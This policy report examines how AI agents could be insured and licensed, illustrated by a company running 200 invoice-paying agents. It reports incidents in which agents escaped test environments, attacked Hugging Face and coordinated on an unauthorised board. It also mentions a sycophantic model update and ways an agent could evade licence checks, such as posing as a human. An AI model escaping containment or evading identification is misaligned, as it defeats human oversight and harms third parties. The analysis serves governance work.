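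Cyber insurers have mostly kept AI in their policies. Claims Journal found that they were generally clarifying how existing wording applies. QBE, for example, still covers an ordinary cyber incident that AI helped to cause. But some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber event. The invoice company could then have a cyber policy that doesn't cover its most likely losses.

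### Policies written for agents

Other insurers have started selling cover specifically for AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists policies from Munich Re and several start-ups, including Armilla. The smallest limit is $2 million and the largest is $50 million. A year's cover can cost as little as a few hundred dollars or as much as several hundred thousand. A $50 million policy would cover about two nights of the invoice company's payments, and a $2 million policy would cover 40 minutes of them.

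Several firms want to make testing a condition of cover, or use it to set the price. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which runs the AIUC-1 certificate, requires agents to pass tests every quarter. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could treat such a standard as a minimum requirement and refuse claims from a customer whose certificate has lapsed. Trout and two of the colleagues work for the company, so they have a commercial interest in this. A customer should ask what happens to its cover if the developer replaces the model between tests.

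Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to act more like a gatekeeper. It wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk with its own money. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported in October that Harbor had raised $10 million. The plan is good in principle, since Harbor would lose money if its monitor missed a fraud. But $10 million is less than half of one night's payments in the invoice example, so Harbor would need a larger insurer behind it to cover many such customers.

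An insurer could also base the price on what an agent does in practice. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses based on an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and what its customers stand to lose. The invoice company could already supply one useful figure, the share of planted forgeries its agents and reviewers catch.

There is some evidence that underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts, aren't yet checking closely how policyholders manage AI risk. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, said their policyholders managed it adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

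### Why a thousand policies may not spread the risk

Insurance works because the bad luck of many separate customers tends to average out. Suppose an insurer sells n policies, and the yearly loss on each typically differs from its average by an amount σ. Let ρ be the correlation between any two policies, which is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. The spread of the insurer's total loss is then:

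spread = σ × √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With 1,000 unrelated policies, the spread is σ × √1,000, or about 32σ. If each pair of policies has a correlation of 0.1, the spread is σ × √100,900, or about 318σ, which is about ten times as much. A small correlation has this large an effect because 1,000 policies make almost half a million pairs.

If σ is $100,000, the insurer's total could easily be $3.2 million above average in the first case and $32 million above it in the second. The insurer therefore needs far larger reserves in the second case, and customers pay for them through their premiums.

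Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. The last two columns divide the spread by the number of policies.

| Correlation | Spread of the total, 1,000 policies | Spread per policy, 1,000 policies | Spread per policy, 10,000 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32σ | 0.032σ | 0.010σ |
| 0.01 | 105σ | 0.105σ | 0.100σ |
| 0.1 | 318σ | 0.318σ | 0.316σ |

Having ten times as many customers reduces the spread in losses per policy by more than two-thirds if losses are uncorrelated, but hardly at all if their correlation is 0.1.

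Haul trucks are usually nearer the top row. A truck with a broken sensor endangers people at only one mine, and rain in Western Australia doesn't affect roads in Nevada. Failures of trucks and tractors aren't completely independent, because a manufacturer could send the same bad update to all of them, but a mine can test an update on a few trucks first.

Agents are probably much lower in the table. Trout and colleagues report that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80% of business use. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models flatter users too much, and took about a week to withdraw it. A similar update that made a model too trusting of letters about new bank details would affect every invoice company using that model. Even without a faulty update, a forgery that fooled the model at one company could work at the others.

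Ordinary software has already shown how large such a loss can be. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Trout and colleagues put the American losses at tens of billions of dollars. They know of no comparable loss from AI agents so far. They also point out that most firms building on AI models keep a second developer's model ready. A backup helps during an outage, which everyone notices, but not when the first model keeps running and makes payment errors that go unnoticed.

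The formula may even understate the danger, because it measures the ordinary spread of losses. A shared fault could give an insurer many years of few claims and excellent results, followed by a year in which most customers claim at once.

Insurers can reduce the correlation by limiting how many customers they insure on one model, or by requiring customers to adopt updates at different times. For now they mostly rely on low coverage limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by a failure in the developer's model. That protects the insurer but leaves the invoice company without cover for the fault it can do least about. The insurer and the company would also need detailed logs to establish whether the model or the company's instructions caused a loss.

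### Making cover compulsory

Several proposals would make companies buy insurance. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators require a minimum amount of cover and that insurers charge more for systems that act more independently. The strongest argument for requiring insurance is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes.

The small payments firm from the discussion of liability had no financial reason to buy a $100,000 safeguard, because it could lose only its own $2 million. If it had to insure against a whole night's losses of $24 million, an insurer would charge at least $240,000 a year without the safeguard and far less with it, so buying the safeguard would save the firm money.

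This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is there. If it charges every firm the same, careful firms gain nothing, and insured firms have less to lose from being careless. Trout's 2025 review of pollution insurance found that cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as oil spills seemed to make them safer. By analogy, insurers may do little about the occasional $500 mistake but take a serious interest in controls that prevent the loss of a whole night's payments.

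A mandate can also become a ban by accident. If the law required $100 million of cover and nobody sold more than $50 million, no company could comply. California's growers likewise worried that an agency too slow to approve their tractors would in effect ban them.

Other proposals focus on the developers of the most advanced models. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends compulsory insurance for disasters, combined with strict liability that only the developer would bear, up to a fixed limit. The 2025 article favours a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, in which developers would cover one another and have a reason to inspect one another's safety work. It would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

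The model is American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, and the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer. As an extreme case, suppose one faulty update made 1,000 companies like the invoice company lose a whole night's payments, $24 billion in all. If the first two layers were the same size as in nuclear power, they would cover $13.5 billion and leave $10.5 billion to taxpayers or the victims.

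*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) objects that capping the nuclear industry's liability does not limit the harm an accident can cause. A public backstop also lets companies keep the profits of a risky activity while others bear its worst losses. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could charge for the backstop and demand safety measures in return, but governments would then need inspectors who could judge whether the measures worked.

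Compulsory cover would make most sense for the invoice company where its agents could lose more of other people's money than it could repay. The regulator would have to read the exclusions as well as check that a policy exists, because a policy that excluded failures of the developer's model would satisfy a simple mandate to hold insurance but pay nothing after the faulty update. If the regulator banned that exclusion, insurers might stop offering the policy until somebody else agreed to cover the largest losses.

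## Writing and enforcing a licence for software agents

A regulator that requires insurance for running agents needs to put that requirement in a licence, along with the limits on money, systems and staffing. No government appears to issue such a licence for ordinary business agents yet, but researchers and legislators have drafted many of its parts, including scales for rating agents' independence, registers of agents and powers to withdraw permission.

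### Levels and certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by how much they leave for the user to do. The last column below applies these levels to invoices.

| Level | The user's role | How an invoice agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk pays the bills and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent split the work, and the clerk can take over any invoice |
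| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks the clerk for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or a payment needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The clerk can read the log and switch the agent off, but nothing more |

The company's 200 agents refer doubtful invoices to the night staff, so they work at level 4.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability, because they can make even a very capable agent ask before every step. They propose an "autonomy certificate" that would set the highest level allowed for an agent with a particular model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit a working agent, with evidence that it never acts more independently than that level allows. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would test the agent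 privately before issuing the certificate. A new model or tool would require a renewal, which could be quicker if the change was minor.

The proposed test could mislead a licensing body. Testers first let the agent work alone, then increase their help until it succeeds often enough, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. An agent that pays the wrong suppliers when left alone could therefore receive a low level, even if it never stops to consult anyone. The licensing body should test directly whether the agent waits for approval.

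Other scales use similar labels for different things. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an agent at A3 works under human supervision, and an organisation sets the level according to how much accountability it will accept. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent at A3 can take consequential actions by itself within set limits. A licence should therefore describe what the agent may do, not just give its level.

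An autonomy level also doesn't measure how much harm an agent could do. Feng and colleagues give the example of a highly autonomous agent whose only tool is a calculator.

### Identifiers and registers

If an agent pays the wrong person, somebody must be able to trace the payment to a licence holder. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to an agent and its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, much as every Boeing 747 has one. According to that paper, identifiers are most justified where AI can have a large impact, such as in financial transactions. If each of the invoice company's 200 agents had its own identifier, the company's bank could block a faulty one and let the other 199 continue.

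*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) describes a directory that could hold these records. A registration authority would check the legal identity of whoever registered an agent and could later renew or revoke the registration.

Registration alone doesn't limit what an agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the EU's register covers only a narrow class of high-risk systems and doesn't tie a system's conduct to its entry. The paper proposes a scheme much closer to a licence, which would record the agent's authority and the person answerable for it, then refuse or escalate any action outside that authority.

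Identifiers may be least reliable when agents behave worst. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July. METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. Individual identifiers could have helped Hugging Face work out what was attacking it, but an agent that escapes its test environment may not show its identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also warns that somebody could steal an agent's identifier.

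### Guidance in Singapore, bills in America

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has published guidance for companies that deploy agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limiting each agent's tools, tying its identity to a responsible person or department, and introducing agents gradually. It also suggests that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. This would prevent a junior clerk from setting up an agent that can approve payments the clerk can't.

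The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. Approving every invoice would take 24 reviewers a night, but IMDA accepts that people can't watch everything at scale, and gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. In May, IMDA added case studies and advice on agents supplied by other companies (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

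Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, covers agents that shop or manage accounts for consumers on large online platforms. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents could use a platform's interfaces, and the commission could remove them from the register. Warner's office (2026) wants the registry to allow quick approval of new services and fast action against those that betray consumers' trust. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle who pays when a registered agent exceeds its instructions. The bill almost certainly wouldn't cover the invoice agents, because they work for a company and pay through a bank.

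A second bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law.

Delaware has drafted something closer to a licence. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a kind of company managed by an AI agent and let businesses test such companies for up to 24 months. A business would apply separately for each use. It would have to submit a testing plan, prove it had enough capital, and swear it could terminate the agent. A state committee would normally decide within 30 days.

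An approved company would receive a registration number, which it would have to disclose to every business it dealt with. It would also have to report adverse events promptly. The official in charge could suspend it immediately for acting outside its approved purpose. Supporters argue mainly that a legal identity makes an agent's conduct traceable and provides a defined target for damages claims (Fortune, 2026).

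In return, the owner would generally not be liable for the AI company's debts if the company had enough capital. Delaware's Secretary of State would set the minimum. If the state accepted $2 million as enough and the agents lost a whole night's $24 million, suppliers could be left $22 million short.

The scheme is also optional. A business would apply to get limited liability or an exemption from some other rule, and a company using agents in its own accounts office could ignore it. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

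### Whether agents should need a licence at all

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes an economic case for licensing. Ordinary contracts may not control agents well because their behaviour is hard to predict, so agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure may need something like an occupational licence. They might have to undergo special training or work only on approved platforms. But the company should hold the licence, because it can replace a banned agent with a new copy in seconds, unlike an accountant who loses a licence and has to stop work.

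*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) is more concerned with excessive restrictions. It argues that websites apply old rules against bots to agents that could benefit their users. It also argues that people should ordinarily be free to use a service through an agent, and that a platform that restricts agents should have to point to actual or reasonably expected harm. A licence requirement would probably pass that test if it covered only agents that could lose large sums of other people's money, but it would fail if it covered every agent.

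### What regulators can already do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

The Commission may soon use these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' answers to its questions. It sent those questions after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according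 to a Euronews report relayed in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more broadly that legislators wrote the act before agents were in wide use, and that its division of enforcement duties, reliance on industry self-regulation and level of government resourcing can all suit agents poorly.

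American states have also focused on developers. California already requires them to report serious incidents, and New York will from January. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

None of these laws licenses a particular use of an agent. An auditor in Illinois could approve a developer's safety procedures the same week the invoice company removed the hold on its payments. The Commission could restrict a dangerous model, but every customer would lose access to it, including those with good controls.

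### A licence for the invoice agents

A licence for a particular use could fit on one page. The draft below uses the limits worked out for the invoice company in earlier sections.

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Holder | The invoice company, with a named manager who can order a stop |
| Task | Up to 200 agents may pay existing suppliers' invoices overnight |
| Permitted systems | The invoice inbox, the purchase and supplier records, and the bank. The agents may not add suppliers or change bank details |
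| Payment cap | No supplier receives more than the company owes it. The night's total may not exceed $24.15 million, with the automatic stop set at $24 million. The bank holds every payment for an hour |
| Staffing | Seven supervisors are signed in, each responsible for no more than 29 agents and 860 payments an hour. If one leaves without cover, 29 agents pause |
| Stop test | Before the first night and every three months, the bank must refuse all new payments within two minutes of a stop order. The company must account for every payment still in the queue |
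| Evidence | Ten nights with two agents, then ten with 20, each including a month-end. Staff check every payment. One wrong payment adds six nights to the stage |
| Reporting | The company reports any wrong payment before the agents next start, giving the dates of the mistake and its discovery. It reports near misses monthly |
| Insurance | $24 million of cover for misdirected payments, with one fault counted as one event and no exclusion for faults in the developer's model |
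| Changes | A new model version, instruction or tool ends permission for 200 agents. The company returns to 20, or to two if the model is very different, and repeats the evidence stages from there |

Some of these terms, such as the three-month interval between stop tests, are judgements that a regulator could reasonably change. The reporting deadline is much shorter than the usual ones in California and New York, because a shared fault could otherwise cost suppliers another night's payments.

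If no insurer will offer the cover the draft requires, the regulator could tie the payment cap to whatever cover the company can buy. With $10 million of cover, the agents could make about 20,000 payments of $500, and staff would have to make the rest.

The condition on changes is stricter than Delaware's draft. The draft would let an owner change an agent's abilities and training without amending the company's operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of the agent remained correct. A vague summary could remain correct even if the model were completely replaced. Under the invoice licence, the company would need a contract requiring the developer to give notice of new versions and keep the old one available during the trial. A developer with thousands of customers might refuse, in which case the company should look for another developer.

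### Finding and stopping unlicensed agents

Driverless tractors are fairly easy to regulate because there are few of them, they work outdoors where people can see them, and dealers usually know who bought them. A software agent is harder to regulate because a company can copy it without buying anything and run it on a computer abroad. The company can also build the agent on an open model, which the developer has published for anyone to run, so the developer cannot cut off access. A regulator would therefore have to rely on other businesses that the agent needs.

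| Who could refuse the agent | What they could check | How the agent could get past them |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Whether a login used for automated payments belongs to a licence holder | It uses a clerk's login |
| An app store | Whether an agent on sale is registered | The company builds its own |
| A cloud provider | Who is renting the computers | It runs on the company's own computers |
| A supplier's website | Whether the agent has a valid identifier | It poses as a human visitor |

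The bank is the best place to check for a licence and to stop the agents. Banks already have to identify their business customers, and they could issue a separate kind of login for agents, tied to the licence number and the payment cap. The regulator could then suspend the licence by telling the bank to block that login.

App stores could cover many small companies that buy ready-made agents. Cloud providers know who their customers are, but they are less useful because they may not know whether a customer's program pays invoices or sorts photographs.

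Identity checks work best where a business deals only with agents or gives them a separate entrance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that requiring identifiers is harder for a business that also deals with other visitors. Warner's bill has a similar gap because, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, it doesn't address an agent that controls a consumer's browser and appears to the platform as that consumer.

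An invoice agent could likewise use a clerk's bank login. A bank should notice if one clerk makes 100 payments a minute all night, but two agents making one payment a minute between them would be much harder to spot. The regulator would have to rely partly on the company's auditors and on employees willing to report this use. An established company also has a lot to lose if it is caught, including its bank account and insurance.

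A criminal has less to lose and won't apply for a licence. Banks can't help when an agent causes harm without moving money, as in the Medicare breach. Licensing could reduce accidents at companies that mean to obey the law, but it would do little against deliberate fraud or agents that escape from a developer's tests.

### Capacity, delay and small companies

The most practical objection is that a regulator could never read all the applications. If 100,000 companies applied and each application took 20 hours to review, the reviews would take two million hours, or about 1,100 people working full-time for a year.

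A class licence would avoid most of the work of reviewing applications. It covers anyone whose activity meets published conditions, without individual approval. Australia licenses wi-fi routers this way. A class licence for agents could cover those that book rooms or spend small sums, provided the spending limit applied to the total a company's agents could spend before a person checked. If only 2% of the companies then needed individual licences, about 22 people could review the applications. If each licence also needed a five-hour review three times a year because of new models, that would take another 17 people.

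Even a well-staffed regulator could cause delays. If a company had to wait 30 days after each of three model changes a year, its new agents would be idle for about a quarter of the year. The draft licence reduces this problem by letting 20 agents keep working while the company gathers evidence. For minor updates, the regulator could accept an outside assessor's test results without a new application.

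Licensing would also favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more work. If an application costs $50,000 to prepare, the cost is about 0.3 cents for each payment the 200 agents make in a year, but about 29 cents for a company with two agents working at the same rate. The software firm that sells the agents could prepare most of the application once for all its customers, and many of the smallest users would need only the class licence. But a large firm could lobby for conditions that its smaller rivals can't afford. The regulator should therefore have to justify each condition by the harm it prevents, as *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes for platforms.

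A licence could also give suppliers false confidence. A supplier that sees a licence number may assume that the government has checked the agents and stop watching for missing payments. Delaware's draft would require companies to tell the businesses they deal with that the state does not endorse the test. That helps, but the draft would also exempt the companies' filings from public records law, so a supplier could not see what they had told the regulator.

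A public register should show each licence's terms and the number of wrong payments reported. To avoid penalising companies that check carefully, it should also show how many planted forgeries each company caught.
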